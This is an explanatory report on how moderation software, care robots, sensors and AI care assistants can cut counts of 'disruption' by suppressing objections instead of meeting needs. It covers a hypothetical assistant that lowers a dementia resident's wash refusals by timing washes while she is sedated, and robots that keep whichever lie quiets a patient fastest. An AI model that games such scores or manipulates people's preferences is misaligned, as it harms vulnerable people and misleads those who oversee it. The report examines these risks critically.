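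Matias observed only people who commented, so he couldn't tell whether the rules made people behave better or attracted better-behaved people. Either would help the community, but only the first would mean the rules changed anyone's behavior.

General appeals to civility have done less well. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) reports a study in which 4,081 people used a simulated social media feed, some after reading one of seven messages designed to encourage empathy, reflection or respect for social norms. None of the messages significantly changed how people engaged with harmful posts.

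Chatbots haven't solved the problem either. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recruited 893 Reddit users who had recently had toxic comments removed. Most talked with a chatbot about their behavior, while a control group agreed to take part but had no conversation. In the second wave, when the chatbots took a gentler approach, 34 percent of conversations showed some reflection and 11 percent showed hostility. One less receptive participant told the chatbot, "Once you get everyone talking mush, you will be happily controlling our thoughts".

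Over the next month, the conversations had no significant effect on toxicity, activity or later removals. Perhaps people who sounded sorry were being polite, or had rarely caused trouble before. Twitter's prompt may also have worked better because it appeared just before people sent the reply. But the Twitter experiment had about 245 times as many participants, so it could detect a 6 percent change that the chatbot study would almost certainly have missed.

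### Rewording the message

Software can also change a message before anyone else reads it. Roblox, which is popular with children, used to replace forbidden language in chat with hash marks. In March 2026 it began to rewrite profanity instead, according to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026). "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!" Everyone in the chat gets a notice that the text has changed, and the original message still counts as a violation against the sender.

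Those safeguards are sensible, because if Roblox stopped recording violations once it had cleaned up the text, its players would appear to have become more polite. But Roblox also wants to reduce the number of hash marks players see and eventually stop using them. Rewording messages serves that goal even if players curse as much as before.

Roblox hopes the feedback will also teach players its rules, and calls the feature "a steering wheel, rather than a stop sign". It gives figures only for earlier measures. In experiments in 2025, warnings and time-outs reduced filtered messages by 5 percent and penalties resulting from abuse reports by 6 percent. These results don't show whether rewording has a similar effect. Its effect might be weaker, because players don't have to rewrite a reworded message to be understood, as they do when it arrives as a row of hash marks.

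Rewording imposes less on writers when they can reject it. In a 2023 experiment, more than 1,500 people discussed politics with an opponent while an AI model suggested more civil ways to phrase their messages. Partners of people who accepted at least one suggestion rated the conversations more highly and were more willing to listen to the other side. BYU News' *AI-powered chat assistance elevates online conversation quality, BYU study finds* reports that people accepted 2,742 suggestions, whereas New Atlas' *AI offers improved civility for polarizing online conversations* reports that the model offered 2,742 and people accepted two-thirds of them.

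One of the researchers, David Wingate, also said that conversations felt less divisive the more often people used the suggestions. That pattern is weaker evidence, because people who accept advice about their tone may be easier to talk to anyway.

It is hard to change the tone of a message without changing what it says. In *Helping or Hindering?*, Park, Park and Jeong (2026) compared AI rewording with blocking on a comment site built for the study. Rewording mainly changed the meaning and emotion of the comments, while blocking mainly changed how people felt about the moderation. A platform that judged the two methods by user complaints could therefore prefer rewording even if rewording altered more of what people meant.

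Research on writing assistants suggests how rewording might shift meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that extensive use of language models led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on the question. The study covered essays, not moderated comments, and the writers had chosen to use the tool. Still, a rewording system with the same tendency would be a poor choice for a forum where people come to object.

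### What the label covers

Moderation software can suppress more than its labels suggest. A *toxicity classifier*, for example, learns from posts that people have marked as offensive, so it also learns their mistakes. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained on such data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. People marking tweets in African American English were significantly less likely to call them offensive when told which dialect they were reading.

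This matters for steering because a speaker who wasn't being abusive can still improve the platform's score by changing dialect.

The problem persisted after the early classifiers. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested several scoring tools on tweets, YouTube comments and interview transcripts, and found that most were still biased against African American English expressions. Tools that reword text could add to this bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models tested preferred standard American English, even when the preceding text was in the dialect.

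Bad classifiers also leave people unprotected. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an adult grooming a child or from a sister planning a surprise. Software can't distinguish the two cases without information about who sent the message and why.

Researchers tested five openly available systems in 11 languages on hateful messages and harmless ones that look similar. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, which widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages.

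Language models can also mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that human labels show toxicity falling by 0.12 percentage points with each level of a reply chain, while labels from two of Anthropic's models, Haiku and Sonnet, show it rising. Rewriting comments to remove the second person eliminated 67 percent of this distortion for Haiku and 73 percent for Sonnet. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the distortion worse.

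People say "you" when they answer each other, so a moderator with this bias could penalize direct disagreement and spare equally hostile remarks about someone who isn't there.

In other cases, the people in charge choose a label that has little to do with rudeness. In a 2013 study, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Criticism of the government and its leaders often stayed up. Censors concentrated on posts about events that might lead people to gather or protest, including posts that supported the government. In a follow-up published in 2014, the researchers submitted their own posts to 100 Chinese sites and found the same pattern.

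Software held some posts for review, but people did much of the reading and deleting, so the studies are evidence about what censors wanted, not what an algorithm learned. They show that a system can allow a lot of anger if its operators define disruption as collective action. A toxicity score would miss this, because censors could delete a polite invitation to a protest and leave up an insult to an official.

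Mahr (2025), in *The algorithm that hates for our own good*, worries that automated moderation elsewhere will treat dissent as toxicity. The column offers no data, and a biased classifier is different from a government policy. But the dialect findings make the concern reasonable, since they show software penalizing speech that its designers did not intend to suppress.

### Abuse also silences people

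An unmoderated site is still not a fair baseline, because abuse can also drive people out of a conversation, and it leaves even less of a record than moderation does. Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, defines a toxic comment partly as one likely to make someone leave a discussion.

In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) placed 520 Americans in six private Reddit communities to discuss politics for four weeks. People who never posted were more likely to see the discussions as toxic and disrespectful. Among those who posted, the people who saw the most toxicity wrote the most. A hostile atmosphere may therefore leave the discussion to the people who mind hostility least, although a survey of perceptions can't prove that hostility kept anyone from posting.

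Two of the communities received stricter filtering and reminders to be civil, but this had no detectable effect on toxicity or on how evenly people participated. Two communities are too few for a strong test, and comments were mild throughout. Paying people $2 for each day they commented did make participation somewhat more even.

Too little moderation can do much more harm. Sabadin and colleagues cite a Facebook-commissioned assessment that concluded the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar.

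Moderation that takes less staff time can also allow more discussion. *The New York Times* used to have staff review every comment, so it opened only some articles to comments. *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) found that the newspaper opened more articles to comments after AI began helping in 2017, while the quality of published comments barely changed. The largest increases were in soft news, such as fashion and theater, and not in articles on contentious social issues. Other things changed at the newspaper over the same period, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

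Participation can also rise or fall under automated moderation. In *The AI Referee*, Kernell and Noh (2026) studied more than 39 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest online news source, before and after it introduced two automated tools against incivility. Uncivil comments became a smaller share of the total after each tool, but the number of comments and commenters fell after the first and rose after the second, a difference that measuring incivility alone would have missed.

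In April 2026, Naver went further and announced that it would close the comments on any article once malicious ones passed a set threshold (The Asia Business Daily, *Naver to Block Comment Sections on News with Excessive Malicious Comments*, 2026). Closing the comments stops further abuse, but it also prevents everyone else from commenting. A small group of determined posters could use the rule to shut down a discussion they dislike.

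### Four ways for the count to fall

Suppose a site receives 1,000 comments a week, of which 100 are abusive, and its software flags all 100. After a change in moderation, the software flags only 50. The drop could have at least four explanations.

| What changed | Comments on the site | Abusive comments on the site | Flagged comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Half the abuse became civil disagreement | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
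| Everyone wrote half as much | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| People responsible for half the abuse left | 950 | 50 | 50 |
| Half the abuse moved into code | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

Measuring the total number of comments as well would show whether people had stopped commenting. This is why Twitter's finding about total replies is useful, and why Facebook's first-week result is harder to interpret than its four-week result. But the total is the same whether people became civil or switched to coded language. To tell the difference, someone has to read comments that the software didn't flag.

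Coded language is common wherever people know that software or censors monitor what they write. Chinese internet users wrote about "river crabs" because the Chinese term sounds like the word for "harmony", the government's euphemism for censorship. TikTok users write "unalive" to avoid words such as "kill" and "suicide". People use such code to discuss censorship or their own mental health, so it isn't always a cover for abuse.

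When a filter starts catching a disguised word, the number of violations it detects can jump even though nobody's behavior has changed. Roblox says its newer filters are better at catching words disguised with numbers and symbols. An improvement like that could make players' behavior look worse in the month it is introduced, while a new disguise could hide violations from the count.

Departures are harder still to interpret, because a platform usually can't see where people go. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Urman and Katz that found explosive growth in far-right groups on the messaging app Telegram around the time that mainstream platforms banned far-right figures. Those platforms would have recorded fewer incidents whether the banned figures calmed down or carried on elsewhere.

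## Trials, sensor studies and case reports from care settings

Many people in care can't leave, complain or invent code words, as people who dislike how a platform moderates them can. A care-home resident with advanced dementia may be unable to explain what is wrong, a detained psychiatric patient can't walk out, and a person with a severe intellectual disability may never have learned to speak. They can still object through behavior, by pushing a hand away, shouting, refusing a meal or staying out of a room.

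Learning is hardest to tell from steering in care settings, because behavior such as shouting is often what a care system is meant to reduce. When a resident stops shouting, there may be no way to find out from her whether the pain went away or she gave up, whereas on a forum someone can read the comments that the software didn't flag.

### Symptom or message

Clinicians use the word *agitation* for behaviors in dementia such as restlessness, pacing, repeated calling out, and verbal or physical aggression. *How do care home staff understand, manage and respond to agitation*, a British interview study, cites an earlier finding that 45 percent of care-home residents with moderate or severe dementia had clinically significant agitation.

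One account treats agitation as a symptom of dementia, caused by damage to the brain just as memory loss is. *Environmental Triggers of Specific Subtypes of Agitation in People With Dementia* gives the International Psychogeriatric Association's definition, which fits this view fairly well. The behavior must persist or recur for at least two weeks and seriously affect relationships or daily life, and no other condition can fully explain it. If agitation is a symptom, less of it is better.

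The other account treats agitation as a way of communicating unmet needs. As dementia progresses, people become less able to meet their own needs or tell anyone about them. *Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia*, a 2026 review of sensors, describes this as the *unmet needs model*. *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms of Dementia as a Means of Communication* argues that many people see such behavior as "disruptive" and so miss the need behind it. *BPSD reconsidered* recommends ruling out unmet needs before diagnosing behavioral symptoms, because the label itself can do harm.

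*Discomfort and agitation in older adults with dementia*, a 2007 study, provides some evidence for the second account. It found that people in more discomfort were agitated more often. The link held for verbal behavior, such as complaining and screaming, and for physical behavior that wasn't aggressive. The correlation with aggression was 0.23, which was not significant, although the study had little power to detect it. These correlations can't establish which came first, since agitation can also cause discomfort, as when someone paces all night.

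The British researchers found that agitation doesn't rise steadily as dementia gets worse, and concluded that brain damage can't fully explain it. The finding is some evidence for that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the disease could damage different parts of the brain in different people.

The two accounts are compatible. According to one theory, dementia lowers the amount of stress a person can tolerate, and the threshold falls further as the day goes on. A cold room could then make a resident scream because the disease has left her less able to tolerate it. *Agitation near the end of life with dementia*, an ethnographic study, found that some staff regarded agitation as part of the disease but still looked for thirst, constipation, fear or boredom. One explained that "the person will not shout for just no reason". Other staff judged agitation in moral terms and were more likely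 to respond with avoidance or criticism.

The disagreement matters most when agitation falls and nobody knows why. The resident is probably better off if the agitation was only a symptom, but if she was expressing a need, calming her without finding the cause leaves that need unmet and removes the main sign of it.

### What the scales count

The most widely used measure of agitation is the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory. A caregiver rates how often a person has shown each of 29 behaviors over the past two weeks, from 1 (never) to 7 (several times an hour). The list includes hitting, kicking and biting, but also complaining, "negativism", trying to get to a different place, and constant unwarranted requests for attention or help, with the caregiver deciding which requests are unwarranted.

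Suppose a resident asks for help several times an hour because her hip hurts. She scores 7 on that item. Her score falls to 1 if she stops asking, whether because a nurse treated the hip or because the staff ignored her until she gave up. The inventory doesn't distinguish these two cases, and neither does the bell count in the invented call-bell example, but researchers use the inventory to decide whether a treatment works.

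Another common questionnaire, the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, asks whether the person refuses to cooperate or won't let people help. Someone who resists being washed by a stranger would count as agitated on this measure, whatever she thinks of the stranger.

The scales are still useful for recording how often behaviors occur, though they aren't meant to explain them. Jiska Cohen-Mansfield, for whom the inventory is named, also helped develop the unmet needs model.

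### A robot seal

Paro is a robot that looks like a baby harp seal. It has sensors under its fur, moves its head and flippers, and coos when people stroke it. Care homes use it in place of live animals, and researchers have tested it in enough randomized trials to pool the results.

*How do “robopets” impact the health and well-being of residents* (Abbott, Orr and colleagues, 2019) reviewed robotic pets in care homes. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies with 705 participants. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) covered 34 trials with 2,476 participants, including children. The table gives their estimates for agitation in standard deviations, where negative numbers mean less agitation.

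| Review | Effect on agitation | 95 percent confidence interval | Significant effect on depression or quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott and colleagues (Paro only) | −0.32 | −0.61 to −0.04 | No |
| Fan and colleagues | −0.36 | −0.56 to −0.17 | No |
| Kim and Jeon | −0.32 | −0.71 to 0.07 | No |

The three estimates are almost identical, at about a third of a standard deviation. In the newest review, Kim and Jeon pooled only four agitation studies, as did Fan and colleagues, but they used a correction that widens the confidence interval when studies are few, so their result isn't statistically significant. They rate the certainty of the evidence on agitation as very low and conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use of care robots.

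Abbott and colleagues also found no significant effect on loneliness, although residents and staff often described an effect in interviews. A small number of trials can easily miss a real benefit, so these results don't show that Paro calms people without making them happier. Fan and colleagues also found lower anxiety in two studies with 102 people. In two trials that used activity armbands, people with a robot spent about half an hour less per day lying down, which is evidence against the suspicion that robots reduce agitation by making people passive.

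The largest Paro trial took place in Australia, where Wendy Moyle and colleagues enrolled 415 people with dementia in 28 facilities. Some facilities used Paro, some used a plush toy that looked the same, and the rest continued usual care. Residents had the seal or the toy for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. In video recordings coded by researchers, people with Paro were less agitated than people who got usual care, but staff ratings on a short version of the Cohen-Mansfield scale showed no significant difference. Paro held people's attention better than the plush toy did, but it was no better at reducing agitation.

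A likely reason for the mismatch is that the videos captured short periods, many of them with the seal in the resident's lap, while the scale covered ordinary life over a longer period. A home that bought Paro to improve residents' agitation scores might therefore be disappointed even if residents enjoyed the seal.

Some residents disliked the robots, and the people with the most to communicate may benefit least. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which people with less agitation and milder cognitive impairment gained more from Paro. The researchers recommended limiting it to people with low or moderate agitation.

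The person running the session also matters. Shoesmith, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Using PARO, a robotic seal, to support people living with dementia*, studied a British hospital ward where psychology staff ran one-to-one sessions and let the patient take the lead. They concluded that the seal needs a skilled facilitator, so some of the benefit may come from spending 15 minutes with an attentive person. They interviewed six staff members, four patients and three relatives. The staff interviews averaged 37 minutes and the patient interviews averaged 8, which suggests how hard it is to get patients' own views even when researchers seek them.

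These trials are not evidence that software steered anyone. Paro learns very little. According to *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of assistive devices, it has a basic model of emotions and can learn to respond to sounds such as a name. It doesn't adjust its behavior to lower an agitation score, and most robots in these trials can't. The trials do show that a robot optimized to lower agitation could score well without detectably improving depression, loneliness or quality of life.

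### Predicting agitation

Sensors come closer to a system that could learn from residents' behavior. Their developers want them to replace caregivers' ratings, which depend on the caregiver's memory, mood and stress.

*An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes* (Bafaloukou, Schalkamp and colleagues, 2025) used data from 63 people living at home in England, most of them with a carer. Motion sensors recorded activity, light and temperature, and a mat under the mattress recorded sleep, breathing and heart rate. Each week, research staff asked the carer or the participant how things had gone, and marked the week as agitated if the person had shown more restlessness or irritability, verbal or physical aggression, or "resistance to care".

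The model learned from 242 agitated weeks and 270 calm ones. It caught about 71 percent of the agitated weeks and wrongly flagged about 25 percent of the calm ones. When its estimates were sorted into red, amber and green so that the team could concentrate on the confident ones, false alarms fell to about 10 percent.

The team then built a tool that simulates how a change in the home might affect the risk of agitation. Adjusting the lighting and the temperature looked most promising in the simulations, but nobody tested these changes in a real home. The tool is also limited by what the sensors measure. A carer's rough way of washing someone could cause a week of resistance, but the model could only link it to factors such as the light, the weather or the person's sleep, because its data contain nothing about how the carer behaved.

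*Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings* (Badawi, Elmoghazy and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of ten patients on hospital dementia units in Canada. The patients wore wristbands that measured pulse, movement, skin temperature and sweat. Cameras filmed the common areas, and software blurred faces and showed each participant as a moving skeleton. Models fitted to individual patients detected agitation from the wristband data with up to 99 percent accuracy, and the video model reached 95 percent. The wristband system also predicted episodes at least six minutes ahead. Ten patients are far too few to establish that the system would work as well on another ward.

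When the system detects agitation in real time, it notifies a health care provider. The accuracy figures measure only the detection, but what matters for steering is what the provider does next. In six minutes, a nurse might prevent the episode by offering a drink, checking for pain or turning off a loud television, or by giving a sedative.

Prevention also makes the data harder to interpret, because when a nurse responds well to a correct warning and the patient stays calm, the warning looks like a false alarm. A team that retrained the model on such records could teach it to ignore the signs that staff respond to best.

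Badawi and colleagues describe agitation as a likely sign of real or perceived unmet needs, but an alert that reads "agitated" doesn't identify the need. Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in dementia care*, warn that tools that summarize behavior can "speak for" a person and reduce them to patterns or risk scores. They also think well-designed AI could help people express their preferences.

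Turning away from a carer might add a point to a resident's score on an agitation scale, but researchers who need the resident's permission can treat the same behavior as a refusal. *Moving beyond 'safety' versus 'autonomy'* (Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues, 2019) studied monitoring technology in three English dementia care homes, where most residents could not give written consent. A relative or other representative first advised on whether the resident would object to taking part. The researcher then learned how that resident communicated and watched for distress during every meeting, as a possible sign of refusal. A resident who turned away could stay out of the study.

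Hall and colleagues spent 175 hours observing these homes and interviewed 24 staff members, nine relatives and three residents. Staff generally accepted that the systems also monitored their work, because they saw this as part of their duty to residents. But they were quick to believe rumors that managers were using the data to judge their performance, even where this wasn't true. There were also doubts about whether the data could prove good care, since a call system can record how fast somebody came to the door but not whether they helped.

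### Correcting, distracting and lying

Human carers already steer residents, often kindly. Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed 14 family carers, care workers and other practitioners about people who lose track of where they are or what time it is (*Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, 2026). Carers often chose not to correct them, because correction could overwhelm or anger the person and any benefit soon wore off. "We don't correct them sometimes", one professional said, because the facts are "not their reality".

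Twelve of the 14 were open to a robot that helped with disorientation, as long as it supported people instead of correcting them. Some thought a machine might irritate people less than a relative who has corrected them all day. Ten emphasized that a human should hear about some situations, such as dangerous ones.

One mental health practitioner imagined a robot that got the person being cared for back to bed without disturbing the carer, and called this a better outcome all around. It might well be, because exhausted carers can't keep anyone at home for long. A family carer in the same study said of looking after a relative, "I just can't do it anymore, nights are the worst". But people get up at night because they are in pain or need the toilet, as well as because they are confused. A robot scored on how often the carer sleeps through the night would do best by sending them back to bed whatever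 the reason.

Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, ask whether robots should tell comforting lies, as some carers do. This practice is called *therapeutic lying*, which means lying for the benefit of the person who hears it. If a woman with dementia asks where her dead mother is, a carer might answer that her mother is coming tomorrow. The truth could make the woman grieve as if for the first time, and she might ask again in an hour.

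Cox and colleagues compare this with less comfortable practices in Norwegian nursing homes. A study found that staff there used distraction, white lies, pressure, offers and threats to get residents to go along with care. Some also seated residents in chairs so deep and low that they couldn't get up. The motive was often safety, but Cox and colleagues point out that understaffing may explain some of these practices, and that they are harder to defend where there are enough staff.

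A comforting lie can stop working after a while, and the carer then has to come up with another. To lie well, a robot would need some freedom to do the same. Cox and colleagues are unsure whether people would accept a robot that invented its own lies, and they reach no general verdict on robot lies. They cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argues that a robot's lie should serve the patient's interests, increase their autonomy, do no harm and be transparent.

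Those conditions would rule out choosing lies by how well they quiet people. A robot that tried several answers and kept whichever ended the conversation fastest would learn to comfort the woman looking for her mother, but it would also learn to put off a man who keeps asking to go home because someone in the care facility is hurting him.

None of the trials and sensor studies described here documents a learning system that reduced residents' objections instead of meeting their needs. The robots barely learned, the English tool only simulated changes, and the Canadian system raised alerts for humans to act on. Sensors that recognize resistance to care and chatbots that learn from people's reactions do exist separately, and a developer could connect them. The ethics literature has not concentrated on this possibility. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in dementia research*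 (Ko and Cho, 2026) sorted the concerns in 18 earlier reviews into six themes: human rights, technical trustworthiness, dignity, equity, governance and the environment. A system that taught residents to stop objecting would raise concerns under several of these themes, but none is specifically about it.

### Antipsychotics as a precedent

Care settings have long quieted people without software. Doctors have widely prescribed antipsychotics, drugs for conditions such as schizophrenia, for agitation in dementia. Sedated residents shout, wander and resist less, so the drugs can appear to work by most measures of disruption.

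In April 2005, the US Food and Drug Administration warned that newer antipsychotics increase the risk of death in older people with dementia. In its analysis of 17 placebo-controlled trials, about 4.5 percent of people taking the drugs died over a typical ten-week trial, compared with 2.6 percent of those taking a placebo. The agency extended the warning to older antipsychotics in 2008. Bafaloukou and colleagues list pneumonia, kidney injury, blood clots and stroke among the drugs' harms.

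The psychiatrist Sube Banerjee reviewed the use of antipsychotics in people with dementia for the British government in 2009. He estimated that about 180,000 were taking the drugs, that up to 36,000 of them might get some benefit, and that the drugs caused about 1,800 additional deaths a year.

The case for antipsychotics is strongest for people who are in severe distress or a danger to themselves or others. Britain's guideline body, NICE, still allows the drugs in those cases but recommends trying other approaches first. A nurse alone on a night shift with a resident who is hitting other residents has few options. The drugs help some people, and refusing them to everyone would also do harm.

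When behavior improves during drug treatment, it can be hard to tell whether the drug caused the improvement. In 2008, Peter Tyrer and colleagues reported a trial in 86 adults with intellectual disabilities who had been aggressive. After four weeks, aggression had fallen by 58 percent on one antipsychotic, 65 percent on another and 79 percent on placebo, so without the placebo group both drugs would have seemed effective.

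American regulators then began scoring nursing homes on their antipsychotic use. In 2012, the agency that runs Medicare started a national campaign to reduce it, and the official share of long-stay residents on the drugs fell from about 24 percent to under 15 percent over the following years. That figure excludes residents with schizophrenia or a few other diagnoses for which the drugs are standard treatment.

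In September 2021, *The New York Times* reported that the share of residents with a schizophrenia diagnosis had risen by 70 percent since 2012. At least 21 percent of all residents were on antipsychotics. Schizophrenia rarely begins in old age, so many of the new diagnoses were probably wrong. In January 2023, the agency announced audits of how homes were recording the diagnosis.

Some of the official improvement was probably real, but homes also improved the number by relabeling residents, without using an algorithm. A learning system with the same target and access to the same records could do this too.

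### Cameras in bedrooms

Oxevision, which its maker now calls LIO, is a camera system for psychiatric patients' bedrooms. An infrared camera tracks movement and estimates pulse and breathing rate, and staff can press a button to see 15 seconds of live video. The system doesn't choose how to treat patients or learn from their reactions, so it isn't itself steering them. It is included here because it shows what can happen to a patient's objection to a safety system.

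*A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology*, a study in a high-secure hospital, explains that staff usually check on patients through a window in the door every 15 to 30 minutes. They can miss an emergency between checks, and repeated in-person checks can cause insomnia, which researchers have linked to agitation, aggression and suicidal behavior. With a camera, staff can confirm that a patient is breathing without disturbing the patient's sleep.

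*‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (Williamson, 2026) reports the maker's claim that its system flagged 935 incidents involving ligatures and 436 of self-harm on the wards of one trust in Essex. Some of those alerts may have saved lives, but the figures count only alerts. Finding out how many deaths or injuries the system prevented would require comparing similar wards with and without it.

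That trust, Essex Partnership, first installed Oxevision in 2020, according to *Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025* (2025) from the Lampard Inquiry, a public investigation of deaths among mental health patients in Essex. Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* (2026) reports that the trust admitted to the inquiry that staff had relied on patients' "implicit consent" to the cameras. In effect, staff took the absence of a recorded objection as agreement.

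Objecting didn't necessarily help. A patient told Novara Media that staff responded to her distress about the camera as though she were being "unreasonably difficult". *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*, an article for doctors, mentions patients who chose to sleep in the bathroom or the corridor instead. A ward could easily record this clear nonverbal refusal as disturbed sleep or poor cooperation.

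In April 2026, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the NHS, partly upheld a complaint from an Essex patient known as Miss B. It found that the trust had not sought her consent, told her enough about the system or turned the camera off when asked, and had kept inadequate records of how staff used it in her care. It also found that the camera had worsened her anxiety, vulnerability and fear, and told the trust to pay her £925. The trust apologized and said it was changing its policies on consent.

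Consent may not be enough to justify constant filming. Rachel Harger, a lawyer for the campaign group Stop Oxevision, told Williamson that asking for consent becomes a formality if there is no good clinical reason to film someone around the clock. The maker's head of patient safety accepted at the inquiry that constant filming could be a very significant invasion of privacy.

Guidance was published years after wards began using the cameras. NHS England published principles for technology on mental health wards on 7 February 2025. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, called the principles vague because they encourage hospitals to act lawfully and ethically but don't require it. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, wrote its *Brief guide* for inspectors partly because some patients had described the technology as unjustified surveillance.

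Researchers disagree about the cameras too. Critics of the high-secure hospital study published a response titled "Surveillance is not safety". In *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"*, Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) replied that they had reported patients' experiences of paranoia and anxiety, and that staff and patients had helped to shape the research. A bedroom camera is a particular problem for a patient who already fears being watched, and staff might read her alarm as a symptom of her illness even though somebody really can watch her.

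Hospitals can let patients object without having to make a scene. Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust tells patients in *Easy Read*, a leaflet in simple language, that they can choose between the camera and a member of staff for checks at night. The number of patients who turn the camera down is also a better guide to what they think of it than the number who complain.

In February 2026 the Essex inquiry also asked several other trusts how they used the system, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026). On 20 October, lawyers for bereaved families urged it to recommend suspending the cameras across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*. Campaigners argue that staff came to rely on the cameras instead of checking patients in person, and that some patients died as a result. Half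 of England's mental health trusts have used the system. Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* reported that the inquiry had not yet decided whether to make an interim recommendation.

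## Who should decide what counts as a disruption

The patient who told Novara Media about her bedroom camera said the staff thought she was being difficult when she objected to it. Disagreements like this matter more when a system learns from a score, because the software will be trained to reduce whatever the score penalizes.

Five parties could decide what counts as a disruption: the system's operator, the person using it, a relative or legal proxy, a regulator or court, and a group of affected people who deliberate together. A hypothetical case helps to compare them.

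Edith is 84, has moderate dementia and lives in an English care home. Most mornings she pushes the carer's hand away at wash time. She is often wet when she wakes, and a rash has appeared on her hip. The home uses an AI assistant that schedules washes, suggests what carers should say, and loses a point for every refusal. It could reduce refusals by learning that Edith accepts a wash in the evening, in a warm room, from a carer she knows, or by learning that she resists less at six in the morning, before her sleeping tablet has worn off.

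### The operator

Somebody has to choose a score before the first resident refuses. The home's managers are well placed to do it because they know the building, the staff and the residents. If the rash becomes an infected sore, they will have to explain it to inspectors and to Edith's family.

But the home also pays for refusals. If residents refuse ten times a day and each refusal takes 15 minutes of staff time, the home would save two and a half hours a day when refusals stopped, whatever the reason. An operator that classes refusals as disruptions therefore has a financial stake in that decision.

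Managers could reply that most employers face temptations like this and that decent ones resist them. They could also pick a better target, such as healthy skin, but that would still reward washing Edith while she is half asleep, since her rash heals just as well whether or not she agreed. The operator's knowledge is a good reason to let it choose among acceptable methods, but a weaker reason to let it decide whether Edith's refusal counts against her. A home left to itself would probably record the push as a failed wash and try again.

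### The user

Edith is the one who feels the cold air and the stranger's hands. An adult who can make her own decisions may refuse a wash for any reason, and it isn't obvious why dementia should leave Edith with no say. Asking people also takes little effort and can reveal preferences that their behavior doesn't show. Twitter users, for example, said they didn't want the political posts that the engagement ranking had picked for them.

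The system may have changed Edith's answer. After three months of early washes, she may stop pushing, and she may nod if someone asks whether she minds.

No one can tell from Edith's behavior alone what she wanted before that. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that an observer can't work out both what people want and how rationally they pursue it without making assumptions about values. Her push could mean that she hates washing, dislikes this carer, or doesn't understand what is happening.

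The way someone asks also affects the reply. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. In a classic experiment, people favored a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the matching death rate. Similarly, Edith may say yes to "Would you like to freshen up?" but push her carer after hearing "I'm going to undress you now." People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong view beforehand, so one yes can make the next more likely. A kind carer can use these effects, and so can software that tests different phrases.

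### Preferences about preferences

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes asking people about their *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. Someone who dislikes exercise and dislikes that about themselves has what the paper calls a *guilty hatred*, while a *righteous hatred* is a dislike the person approves of.

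Edith could have either kind. If she has always prided herself on being clean and wishes that washing didn't frighten her, a system that made it less frightening would be helping her. If she thinks strangers have no business undressing her, the same change would wear down one of her convictions. She may also care how the change comes about, and might be glad to lose her fear through weeks with a patient carer but appalled to lose it through a sedative.

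On this view, people welcome some of the changes a system causes in them, so it is a mistake to treat every departure from a baseline as suspect, as penalties based on safe shifts roughly do. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users how an item is likely to change them and ask before recommending it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the tastes it has inferred, so that someone could reject a supposed taste for 1970s musicals.

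They admit that this wouldn't end manipulation, since a system could change the meta-preference first and then get genuine permission to change other preferences. Their main reassurance is that meta-preferences are more stable than other preferences. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But they add that a chronic illness can change meta-preferences too. Dementia may well be one, so this protection could be weakest for people like Edith.

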